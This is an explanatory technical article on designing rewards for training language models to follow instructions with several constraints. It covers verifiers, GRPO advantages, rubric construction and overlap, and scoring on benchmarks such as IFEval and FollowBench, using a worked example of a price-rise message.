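# Reward design for instruction following with multiple competing constraints

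## Instructions with several constraints, and how a reward trains a model to follow them

Instruction following is a language model's ability to meet the requirements in a user's request. Requests often contain several requirements. Developers train models on such requests with reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward design is the choice of that scoring procedure. When a request has several requirements, the designer also has to decide how to weigh success on one against failure on another.

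### An instruction with four constraints

Suppose a company that delivers weekly food boxes asks a model to write a message announcing a price rise to its customers. The instruction places four constraints on the message:

- c1: use at most 80 words;
- c2: give all three reasons for the rise (dearer ingredients, better pay for drivers, recyclable packaging);
- c3: keep a warm tone;
- c4: never use the word "sorry".

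A program can count words and search for "sorry", so c1 and c4 are hard constraints. The other two are soft constraints, because checking them takes judgement. A message can mention the drivers' pay in many ways, and a keyword search can't determine whether its tone is warm. "Hard" refers to how a constraint is checked, not how difficult it is to follow, so avoiding "sorry" is a hard constraint even though it is very easy.

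A verifier decides whether a response meets a constraint. For a hard constraint, it is usually a short program. For a soft constraint, it is usually a second language model, called a judge, that reads the instruction and the response and outputs yes or no. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of verifier on pairs of responses, where the verifier had to pick the one that followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code picked correctly in 60.6% of cases and a judge in 31.5%. When the worse response broke only soft constraints, the judge picked correctly in 48.1% of cases and code in 13.2%. Using code for hard constraints and the judge for soft ones gave 58.1% overall, well above either alone. This is good evidence for combining them, but the combination still failed to pick the better response in about four cases out of ten.

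The split has since become common. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, uses Python functions to check whatever a program can check. A judge handles the rest, such as whether a suggested dish avoids shellfish when the user mentioned an allergy in the first turn. The multi-constraint instructions in *Rufus-Air* have two to six constraints each, and those in the *VerIF* training set average 6.2, so four is an ordinary number.

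### Learning from sampled responses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The same instruction therefore yields different responses on different draws. In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of the policy. At each training step the policy samples responses to an instruction, the verifiers check them, a formula converts the results into rewards, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters, written θ. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the adjustment to one line, which for a whole response reads:

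change in θ ∝ A × ∇θ log π(response | instruction)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and the gradient ∇θ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more probable. The factor A, called the advantage, is how much better the response scored than a typical response to the same instruction. A positive advantage moves the parameters along this gradient, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. If the advantage is zero, the response causes no change.

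Training with a reward doesn't require anyone to write a correct answer, but the policy must be able to produce good responses at least occasionally. Before training, Peng and colleagues checked this on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with constraints that a program can check. Two models did more than 20% better with 64 attempts than with one. Training then made the rare successes more common. One of the two models, a version of the open model Tülu 3, fully followed 68.4% of IFEval prompts on a single attempt before training and 84.5% after.

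### Two scores for four responses

Suppose the policy samples four responses to the price-rise instruction. Response A is short and warm but leaves out a reason. Response B gives every reason and runs to 110 words. Response C is brief, curt and incomplete, and D is warm, long and still missing a reason. None of them contains "sorry". With 1 for a constraint met and 0 for a constraint missed, the outcomes are:

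| Response | c1: at most 80 words | c2: all three reasons | c3: warm tone | c4: no "sorry" | All-or-nothing score | Fractional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last two columns hold the two basic ways of turning a row of outcomes into one number:

all-or-nothing score = c1 × c2 × c3 × c4

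fractional score = (c1 + c2 + c3 + c4) / 4

The product is 1 if every constraint is met and 0 otherwise. The fractional score is the share of constraints met. Both extend to any number of constraints, and their names vary between papers. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls the product "all-or-nothing" and the fractional score "constraint satisfaction rate". Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, call them instruction-level and constraint-level accuracy, and Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, call them "all-pass" and "pass-rate". Either score can be used to evaluate a finished model or as the reward for training one.

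### From rewards to advantages

To compute an advantage, the training algorithm needs an estimate of what a typical response would have scored. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, gets the estimate from a second network, usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples several responses to the same instruction, a response group, and compares them with each other. For response i in a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

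Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. With the fractional score as the reward, the four responses above have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.125. A and B each get (0.75 − 0.625) / 0.125 = +1, and C and D each get −1. Training then makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the update raises the probability of everything in A, including the passage that skips a reason, and lowers the probability of everything in D, including its warm phrasing. GRPO also keeps the policy from changing too fast by limiting the effect of any large shift in a token's probability during an update and by penalizing the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Neither mechanism depends on how the designer scores the constraints.

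Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, which matters for reward design. In a group with fractional rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the best response leads by one constraint out of four, and its advantage is about +1.73. In a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the best response leads by the full range of the reward, but its advantage is still about +1.73. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the two advantages become 0.19 and 0.75. However, this variant gives less weight to prompts on which only one or two responses succeed, and those can be the most instructive.

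When all rewards in a group are equal, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantages to zero directly. Under the all-or-nothing score, all four responses in the table above get 0, and B gets no credit for its complete list of reasons. The advantages are also zero when every response in a group succeeds. In both cases, the rewards contribute nothing to the update, though the drift penalty may still pull the policy towards its reference copy.

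The same cancellation can happen to a single constraint. All four responses avoid "sorry", so c4 adds 0.25 to each fractional reward and to their mean, and the 0.25 cancels when the mean is subtracted. Only constraints on which the responses differ can affect the advantages.

How often a group provides no training signal depends on difficulty. If each response succeeds with probability p and rewards are 0 or 1, a group of n responses contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. *DRIFT* (2026), a training method that treats problems differently according to their difficulty, uses this calculation to show that at least 83.2% of groups produce a nonzero advantage when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. That figure matches groups of eight. At p = 0.01, only about 8% of such groups would produce one. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, discards groups with uniform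 results and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This makes training steadier and faster, but the policy still learns nothing from the discarded prompts, including those it always fails.

### Three ways in which constraints compete

Success rates fall as constraints accumulate, partly because the probabilities of satisfying each constraint multiply. Yamashita and colleagues tested a four-billion-parameter model on prompts with one to five program-checkable constraints. Before training, it fully satisfied 56.1% of prompts with one constraint and 3.7% of prompts with five. If each constraint had an independent 56.1% chance of being satisfied, the rate for five would be 5.6%, close to the observed rate. After GRPO training with the fractional reward, the rates were 90.1% and 20.5%, while independence would give 59% for five. Prompts with five constraints may contain harder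 constraints, which would account for some of the gap. Competition between constraints may also contribute, and it takes three forms.

Constraints **contradict** each other when no response can satisfy all of them. If the company also asked for the message to open with "We are sorry to tell you", that requirement would contradict c4. An all-or-nothing reward would then be 0 for every possible response.

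**Tension.** Constraints are in tension when a response can satisfy them together but rarely does. The length limit and the three reasons are an example. A and C stay within 80 words and omit a reason, B gives all the reasons and runs over, and D fails on both counts. The two are compatible all the same, as this message of 68 words demonstrates:

> Dear friends, thank you for ordering from us this year. From 1 March, your weekly box will cost $24 instead of $21. The extra $3 goes towards more expensive flour and butter, better wages for our drivers, and recyclable packaging for every box. We look forward to cooking with you through the spring.

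In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) measure how compatible two constraints are by dividing the share of responses that satisfy both by the share that satisfy the rarer one. In the table, c2 and c3 score (1/4) / (1/4) = 1, because the one response with all the reasons is also warm. The score for c1 and c2 is 0 / (1/4) = 0. Contradictory constraints would also score 0 if each were satisfied separately, so a score of 0 doesn't show whether a pair is impossible or the policy has not yet satisfied both. A single response that satisfies both, like the message above, shows that the pair is possible.

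An easy constraint can crowd out a difficult one because both earn the same reward. Under the fractional reward, a warm tone and a complete set of reasons are each worth 0.25. Three of the four responses already have the tone and only one has the reasons, so a policy can earn more reward by perfecting its tone while its messages stay incomplete.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues looked for this effect by training a small model with GRPO, using the number of satisfied constraints as the reward. Constraint types the model already handled well improved consistently. Gains on the more difficult types varied widely, and some that started with very low success rates hardly changed. The researchers propose two causes. One is that every satisfied constraint earns the same reward, and the other is that the policy has no successes to reinforce on a constraint it almost never meets. Comparing accuracy before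 and after training cannot distinguish between these causes.

A programming task from Yamashita and colleagues gives a starker case. The policy had to build a program that outputs "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, with a separate check for each input from 1 to 60. When the reward was the fraction of checks passed, a wrong output for 33, the only multiple of both, lowered it by 1/60. After 153,600 sampled programs, policies trained on this reward passed an average of 98.07% of checks but had a 0.03% chance of giving the correct output for 33.

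### From preference models to rubrics

Rewards that check each requirement separately are fairly new. Lambert traces the older approach to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. People chose between pairs of short clips of agents playing Atari games, a network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the method to instruction following in 2022, with a reward model trained on human comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Such a model outputs one number for overall preference, so we can't tell from a low number whether the response was too long or too cold.

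In 2024, Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, added a final training stage in which programs checked the answers to about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 applied the idea to reasoning on a much larger scale the following year. Programs give definite results, but only for checks that can be written as code. Peng and colleagues point out that the instruction-following part of Tülu 3's training covered hard constraints but not soft ones.

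Rubric rewards extend the approach to requirements like c2 and c3. A rubric is a list of criteria for one instruction, and a judge can check the criteria that no program can. Lambert dates the method's growth to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to use reinforcement learning on tasks without a single verifiable answer. Rubrics as Rewards, one of the early methods, also gives each criterion a weight. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts has a rubric of ten criteria, ranging from the exact number of artifacts to whether the language stimulates curiosity.

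## Breaking an instruction into a rubric

Each of the four constraints in the price-rise message converts directly into a yes/no question. Most requests take more work because users mix their requirements with background in running prose. In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 30% of real requests to language models contain constraints. To extract these constraints, they had GPT-4 split each request into a task, its context and its constraints, which worked more reliably than splitting it into only a task and constraints.

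The quality of the list affects how well a model follows the instruction. In DeCRIM, a model drafts a response, a critic model checks the draft against a list of constraints, and the first model revises whatever failed. This improved the open model Mistral's score by 4.8% on real requests and 1.2% on IFEval when a model wrote the list, and by 7.3% and 8.0% when the list was perfect. The experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, but a reward computed from a faulty list has the same faults.

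### What makes a good criterion

*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of instructions in six languages, uses criteria that GPT-4o wrote under set rules. Each criterion must be a yes/no question based on the explicit wording of a specific part of the instruction. It must also be atomic, covering a single aspect that a judge can assess independently of the others.

It is easy to write a criterion that isn't atomic. "Maintain a neutral but informative tone" contains two requirements, since a text can be neutral and tell the reader nothing. If a single criterion covers both, a neutral but empty text and an informative but slanted one would each get a "no" and receive the same reward.

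Two annotators checked GPT-4o's criteria for 60 of the instructions. They found that 99.8% of the criteria were explicit in the instruction and 95.9% were atomic. The criteria covered every requirement in 93.3% of the instructions.

It is harder to decide how finely to split. The finest split turns c2 into three criteria, one for each reason, so the rubric for the price-rise message grows from four criteria to six. Response A, which gives two of the three reasons, now scores 5/6, or about 0.83, instead of 0.75. The policy now earns reward for each additional reason. But the reasons also make up half of the rubric instead of a quarter, so the split changes the relative importance of the constraints even though nobody chose new weights.

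For *IF-RewardBench*, a test set for judges, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) instruct the model that writes their checklists to merge constraints that depend on each other. In one of their examples, the instruction calls for exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, but the checklist splits "exactly one sentence" into "fewer than 2 sentences" and "at least 1 sentence". A response with two sentences in single quotation marks breaks both rules and still meets one of the three criteria, as any response containing a sentence would. This credit cancels in GRPO, but it inflates the model's score on a benchmark.

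### Five errors in a checklist

For *IF-RewardBench*, a language model drafted most of the checklists and human annotators then revised all of them. Their guidelines list five kinds of error. Applied to the price-rise message, they look like this:

| Error | Example of a faulty criterion | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "The message meets all the requirements" | The judge has nothing definite to check |
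| Omitted | No criterion for c4 | A message with "sorry" in it loses nothing |
| Expired | "At most 120 words", from an earlier turn that the user has since corrected | A message of 110 words earns credit |
| Fabricated | "The message offers a discount" | The policy learns to promise discounts |
| Misparaphrased | "The message gives at least one of the three reasons" | An incomplete message earns full credit |

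A constraint can expire in a conversation when a later turn replaces it. To repair a list, the annotators had to trace every item back to the instruction or the conversation, add what was missing, remove duplicates, and word each item so that it made sense on its own. "Does the message avoid that word?" fails the last requirement because a judge given only this question can't identify the word.

### Branches, sequences and scopes

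A flat list of correct criteria can still misrepresent an instruction, because some constraints apply only under a condition or after another step. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that covers such cases. It distinguishes three ways of combining constraints:

- **And:** all the constraints apply together, as in the price-rise message.
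- **Chain:** tasks follow one another, such as giving the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its impact.
- **Selection:** a condition decides which constraints apply. For example, the description of a painting should be in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

These structures can nest, so one branch of a selection can contain a chain or another selection. In a sample of 600 instructions from a commercial chat service, selections and nested structures appeared mainly in requests from business and research users.

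Suppose the painting is the *Mona Lisa*, so the description should be in Chinese. A flat list of questions would include both "Is the description in English?" and "Is the description in Chinese?" A description in either language gets a yes on exactly one of them, so the wrong language earns the same reward as the right one.

ComplexBench avoids this by recording which questions depend on which. If r(q) is 1 when a response passes question q and 0 when it fails, the adjusted result is

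r′(q) = r(q) × r(p₁) × r(p₂) × …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the questions on which q depends. In a selection, every question about a branch depends on whether the response chose the correct branch. In a chain, the questions about each task depend on those about the task before it. Take a chain of three tasks with two questions each, and a response that fails only the first question. A flat list gives it 5/6. Under the dependency rule it keeps one point for the other question about the first task and loses the remaining four, so it gets 1/6.

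To test the rule, the researchers compared automatic scores with human preferences on 500 pairs of responses. The scores matched human preferences on 61.4% of pairs with the rule and 57.4% without it, a difference of about 20 pairs. This modestly supports using the rule in evaluation. But when the rule is used as a training reward, the policy gets no signal about the quality of the steps that follow an early mistake.

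A model can also choose the correct branch without reading the condition. In ComplexBench's two-branch instructions, annotators had placed the correct branch first about 70% of the time, so a model that always took the first branch would have done well. ComplexBench added variants with different conditions until each position was correct equally often. Training data would need the same balancing, since a policy can learn to favor one position.

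Other constraints apply to each paragraph or item rather than to the whole text. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a training method for such constraints, describes each one by its scope, target and range. For "each paragraph has at most 40 words", the scope is every paragraph, the target is the number of words, and the range is 0 to 40. A scope can also be the whole response, a position such as the last sentence, the units that meet a condition, or a nested combination such as the last sentence of every paragraph. The models tested satisfied constraints on the whole response most often and constraints with nested scopes least often.

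Scope causes two difficulties for a rubric. For the instruction "generate 10 titles, each containing 8 words", a yes/no criterion gives the same "no" to a response with one faulty title as to a response with ten. *ScopeIF* addresses this with a reward that depends on how far a response misses. The second difficulty is that a program must find the titles before it can count their words, and responses mark titles in many different ways. A constraint that seems checkable by code can therefore include a step that needs judgement. *ScopeIF* has the judge write a small counting program for each response.

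### Who writes the criteria

Experts write the most trusted rubrics. For AdvancedIF, a benchmark from Meta, He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, had the same person write each prompt and its criteria, up to 20 of them, so that the rubric would reflect what the writer of the prompt wanted. Other experts then reviewed it. One of their rubrics belongs to a conversation about hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States:

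1. The response recommends 5–8 hikes in the Ozarks.
2. Each section has the trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header.
3. One to three brief paragraphs follow the header.
4. The hikes run from the shortest average time to the longest.
5. Each section ends with the time for the hike.
6. The times have the format "Xhrs Xmins".
7. New trails replace two that the previous turn had included.

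The rubric is more orderly than most requests, but it isn't fully atomic. Item 2 requires headers to be bold, italic and underlined, and the expert who checked one response marked it as failed because the headers were only bold. The other six items passed, so the fractional score is 6/7, or 0.86. With separate criteria for bold, italic and underlined, it would be 7/9, or 0.78. Items 2, 3 and 5 apply to every section, and item 6 has nothing to check if item 5 fails completely.

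Writing such lists by hand for a large training set is impractical, so Meta trained a model to do it for its training method, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning). He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert rubrics and tested it on others that they had held back. A language model matched the generated criteria to the experts' criteria by meaning. Precision is the share of generated criteria with a match among the experts' criteria, and recall is the share of the experts' criteria that the generator found. The F1 score combines them:

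F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fine-tuning raised it from 0.639 to 0.790. At that score, if precision and recall were equal, about one in five generated criteria would have no counterpart in the expert rubric, and the generator would miss about one in five expert criteria. Not all of these mismatches are errors, since two experts would also write somewhat different lists. But a missed criterion matters more in training than an awkwardly worded one, because the policy gets no reward for meeting it.

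Models without such training do worse. *XIFBench* shows that GPT-4o can extract explicit requirements accurately, but experts also include criteria that the prompt doesn't state. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared generated rubrics with human ones for medical conversations and research tasks. Without examples, the models captured the general intent but missed the fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. Giving them rubrics for similar requests brought their output closer to the human rubrics.

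### ComplexConstraints

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), published by the data company Surge AI, describes four design decisions in writing criteria for training. Surge AI also supplied the expert annotations for AdvancedIF.

They aim for what they call "maximum viable atomicity", the smallest unit that still means something. Splitting criteria further can reward confident mistakes. Suppose the price-rise message must say that the price goes from $21 to $24, and the rubric has one criterion for mentioning $21 and another for $24. A message announcing a price cut from $24 to $21 would satisfy both, but it would fail a single criterion that covered the whole statement.

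The second decision is to write criteria for the user's intent as well as the literal words. For example, someone who summarizes a Spanish economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish doesn't need a list of beginner's vocabulary. Before writing any criteria, the experts read several responses and restate what the user wants and why. Writing criteria for intent conflicts with *XIFBench*'s rule against inferring requirements. That rule protects against fabricated criteria, while criteria for intent cover requirements that users leave unstated but depend more on the writer's judgement.

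The expert also runs a calibration test on each criterion. They grade a reference response by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict, then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. A criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration" failed this test when the judge flagged "his heart". The expert rewrote the criterion to define alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

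Finally, the experts adjust the difficulty of each task until strong models satisfy some of its criteria but rarely all of them.

The resulting dataset, ComplexConstraints, has a public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria and a separate training set of 1,000 prompts. Each training prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19. Business writing accounts for 39% of the training prompts and scheduling for 22%. One expert drafts the prompt, a reference response and the criteria, and a second expert reviews them. In June 2026 the best model on the public leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks. If each task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met each one about 95.6% of the time would get the same score.

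Mehta and colleagues divide criteria into three kinds. Required criteria describe what the response must do, bonus criteria add reward when a response meets them, and penalty criteria subtract reward when a response violates them. The reward is

r = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated)

where α and β set the sizes of the bonus and the penalty. Suppose c1, c2 and c3 are required, c4 carries a penalty with β = 0.5, and there are no bonus criteria. Response B meets two of the three required criteria and avoids "sorry", so it gets 0.67. If it contained "sorry", it would get 0.17.

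Under GRPO, a penalty for violating criteria is equivalent to a bonus for meeting them. The share of penalty criteria violated equals 1 minus the share met, so the penalty term equals −β + β × (share of penalty criteria met). The −β is the same for every response, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The three kinds of criteria therefore differ only in how much each one counts.

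The main training experiment didn't use bonuses or penalties. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 tasks with every criterion required, which reduces the formula to the fractional reward. GPT-5-mini served as the judge. The results were:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ComplexConstraints tasks, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, share of tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
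| MultiChallenge, share of tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |

On the held-out tasks, the trained model nearly matched an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times its size, which met 73.9% of the criteria. On MultiChallenge, which consists of conversations with several turns, the trained model improved most at remembering earlier instructions, from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training prompt had only one turn. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one prompt uses the same skill as tracking them across turns.

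These gains are large for so few examples, but they come from a single training run. AdvancedIF is not a fully independent test, because Surge supplied the annotators for both datasets. The MultiChallenge result is better evidence that the improvement carries over. Neither result shows how much the expert rubrics contributed. Measuring that would take a second run on the same prompts with criteria written by a model. Mehta and colleagues cite the closest evidence, which comes from RubricBench, another 2026 benchmark. There, the same judge's verdicts were about 27 points more accurate with human rubrics than with model-written ones.

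### Whether an instruction is the sum of its parts

Adding up criteria makes sense only if a response that satisfies all of them also satisfies the request. Even when every criterion is correct, a response can meet them all and still not do what was asked. For example, the message "Flour is expensive. Our drivers earn more. Our packaging is recyclable. Your box now costs $24." mentions all three reasons but never presents them as reasons for the price rise. A judge that checks only whether the reasons are mentioned would pass it on c2.

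*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tries to prevent this in its instructions to the model that writes the rubrics. Criteria should cover not only whether a response mentions A or B, but also how the elements work together, whether later passages build on earlier ones, and whether each passage advances the task. For the price-rise message, such a criterion might be "Would a customer understand why the price is going up?"

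There is some direct evidence that judging parts can lose information about the whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared two ways of judging whether a reference text supports an answer. The judge either split the answer into claims and checked each one, or applied a rubric to the whole answer. On ASQA, a dataset of questions, the holistic method was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate for all four judges, mainly because it was better at recognizing partly supported answers. The gap was smaller on a second dataset, and on a third the claim-by-claim method did at least as well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, offers an explanation for tasks that demand completeness: after a fine split, the judge may no longer notice what is missing from the whole. The comparison applies only in part here, because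 it split answers into claims rather than instructions into criteria, but it does favour keeping at least one criterion for the response as a whole.

### When criteria overlap

A sum can also count the same requirement twice. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, therefore requires that no two criteria overlap and that together they cover the complete answer. This is difficult in practice. One of the model examples in *XIFBench* splits "a short, concise summary" into separate criteria for "short" and "concise". Another has both a criterion for concision and a limit of three sentences.

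The price-rise message shows what such overlap can do. Suppose a rubric writer adds "Is the message concise?" and then "Is the message short?" to the original four criteria, and the judge answers yes for A and C and no for B and D, matching the results for the word limit. The fractional rewards, with the GRPO advantages in brackets, become:

| Response | Original four criteria | With "concise" | With "concise" and "short" |
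|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, warm, one reason missing | 0.75 (+1.00) | 0.80 (+1.41) | 0.83 (+1.34) |
| B: long, warm, all reasons | 0.75 (+1.00) | 0.60 (0) | 0.50 (−0.45) |
| C: short, curt, incomplete | 0.50 (−1.00) | 0.60 (0) | 0.67 (+0.45) |
| D: long, warm, one reason missing | 0.50 (−1.00) | 0.40 (−1.41) | 0.33 (−1.34) |

B is the only response with all three reasons. One redundant criterion reduces its advantage to zero, and two make it negative. With two, training would make the complete message less likely and the curt, incomplete one more likely. The all-or-nothing reward doesn't have this problem as long as the judge gives redundant criteria the same score, because multiplying by the same 0 or 1 again doesn't change the product.

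*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a similar reversal in evaluation. One response about longer hours explained both benefits and drawbacks, but a less informative response scored higher because its recommendation satisfied three overlapping criteria.

To find redundant criteria, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests imagining the rubric without the criterion. The criterion is redundant if removing it would change only how points are distributed, not what the rubric evaluates. A prerequisite for another criterion is not redundant. Code must compile before it can pass its tests, but compiling and passing are separate achievements and deserve separate criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) automates the check with a language model, which rejects a new criterion if an existing one covers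 at least 70% of its meaning. For example, "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" count as the same criterion.

Statistics alone can't show which criteria to remove, because good responses tend to do well on all of them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measured the dependence between verdicts on different criteria and found that a single score for the response's overall quality accounted for 72.8% to 85.3% of it. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria designed to be distinct probably measured only two or three underlying qualities, but each contributed information to the decision to accept or reject some of the work.

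*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria during training so that the policy can't adapt too closely to any of them. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability 0.2 removes all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). To handle this overlap, the method groups criteria with similar wording and drops the whole group at once, which removes the requirement 20% of the time.

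*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) instead keeps near-duplicates. It has language models write criteria from the perspectives of several roles and deletes only exact repetitions, because a requirement that several roles arrive at independently may be important. This is plausible if the perspectives are independent, but when one model plays all the roles, the repetition may reflect only that model's habits. If a requirement deserves more influence, giving a single criterion a larger weight has the same effect as repeating it and makes the choice visible.

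## Benchmarks and scores for multi-constraint instruction following

A benchmark for instruction following is a fixed set of prompts with a verifier for each constraint. Its main score depends on whether the designers count the constraints satisfied or the responses that satisfy every constraint.

### Counting constraints or counting responses

Per-constraint accuracy is the share of individual constraints that a model meets across the benchmark. The pass rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint in their prompt, which is the average of the all-or-nothing score. If a model meets each constraint with probability p and the constraints are independent, its pass rate on prompts with n constraints is pⁿ:

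| Per-constraint accuracy | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A model with 90% accuracy per constraint satisfies ten constraints together only 35% of the time. Raising its per-constraint accuracy to 95% increases that pass rate to 60%.

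Constraints also differ in difficulty, so their number is only a rough guide to how hard a prompt is. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues built a benchmark with up to ten constraints per prompt and also measured GPT-4o on each constraint alone. The model always succeeded at adding a title, putting the text in quotation marks and avoiding commas. Its success rate was 62% for a specific character count, 73% for a sentence count and 87% for a paragraph count. If the constraints were independent, it would satisfy the first three together 100% of the time and the last three together 39% of the time.

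The pass rate also depends on how the failures are distributed across responses. The four sample messages about the price rise meet 10 of their 16 constraints, or 62.5%, but none meets all four, so the pass rate is 0%. Two perfect messages and two that meet one constraint each would have the same per-constraint accuracy but a pass rate of 50%.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues studied this spread using responses from 15 models to AdvancedIF prompts. They repeatedly drew groups of 128 responses and kept only the groups with a per-constraint accuracy of about 68%. Groups that did about equally well on every constraint had higher pass rates than groups that did very well on some and badly on others. Per-constraint accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how often a user gets everything they asked for.

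### IFEval and its two ways of scoring

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of constraints that a program can check. It has 541 prompts, most with one to three constraints from a list of 25 types, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. The researchers appended random constraints to simple requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and checked every prompt by hand.

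Programs can reject responses that follow the instruction. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type make an exact text match fail. IFEval therefore reports two scores. Strict scoring checks the response as written, while loose scoring also checks edited copies and gives credit if any version passes. The possible edits are deleting the asterisks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line. Applying or skipping each edit gives 2³ = 8 versions, including the original.

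Loose scoring removes some false failures and adds some false passes. A 78-word price-rise message that follows the line "Sure, here is your message:" brings the response to 83 words, so it fails the 80-word limit under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring, which seems fair. But the 110-word response B would also pass if its last line had at least 30 words. Since loose scoring checks each constraint separately, a response can meet a word limit with its last line removed and a keyword requirement with that line kept, even if no single version meets both.

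Two reports on identical responses could differ by more than eight points depending on which score they use. For the same GPT-4 responses, the pass rate was 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, while per-constraint accuracy was 83.6% and 85.4%, respectively.

### FollowBench and InFoBench

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints to a request one at a time, up to level 5. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1 and for five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2. The researchers took the initial requests from existing datasets and online platforms. Language models suggested many of the added constraints, and people reviewed them. The benchmark has 820 instructions. Programs check closed-ended answers, and GPT-4 judges open-ended ones.

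The judge receives every earlier version of the instruction, which helps it identify what each level added. In a test on 100 cases, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 88% of the time. Without the earlier versions, agreement fell to 79%.

The version of GPT-4 that Jiang and colleagues tested had these scores:

| Level (number of constraints) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
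| Pass rate | 84.7% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 61.9% |
| Per-constraint accuracy | 84.7% | 77.0% | 75.3% | 77.0% | 72.3% |

Failures at level 5 were concentrated in a minority of responses, which met only about 27% of their constraints on average. The pass rate was 61.9%, whereas an accuracy of 72.3% would give a pass rate of about 20% if failures were independent.

FollowBench also reports how many consecutive levels a model passes, starting from level 1. A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 scores 2. GPT-4 averaged 3.3, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as an upper limit of about three constraints. However, when GPT-4 failed at one level, it also failed at higher levels in only 42.2% of cases, so its failures don't mark a clear limit.

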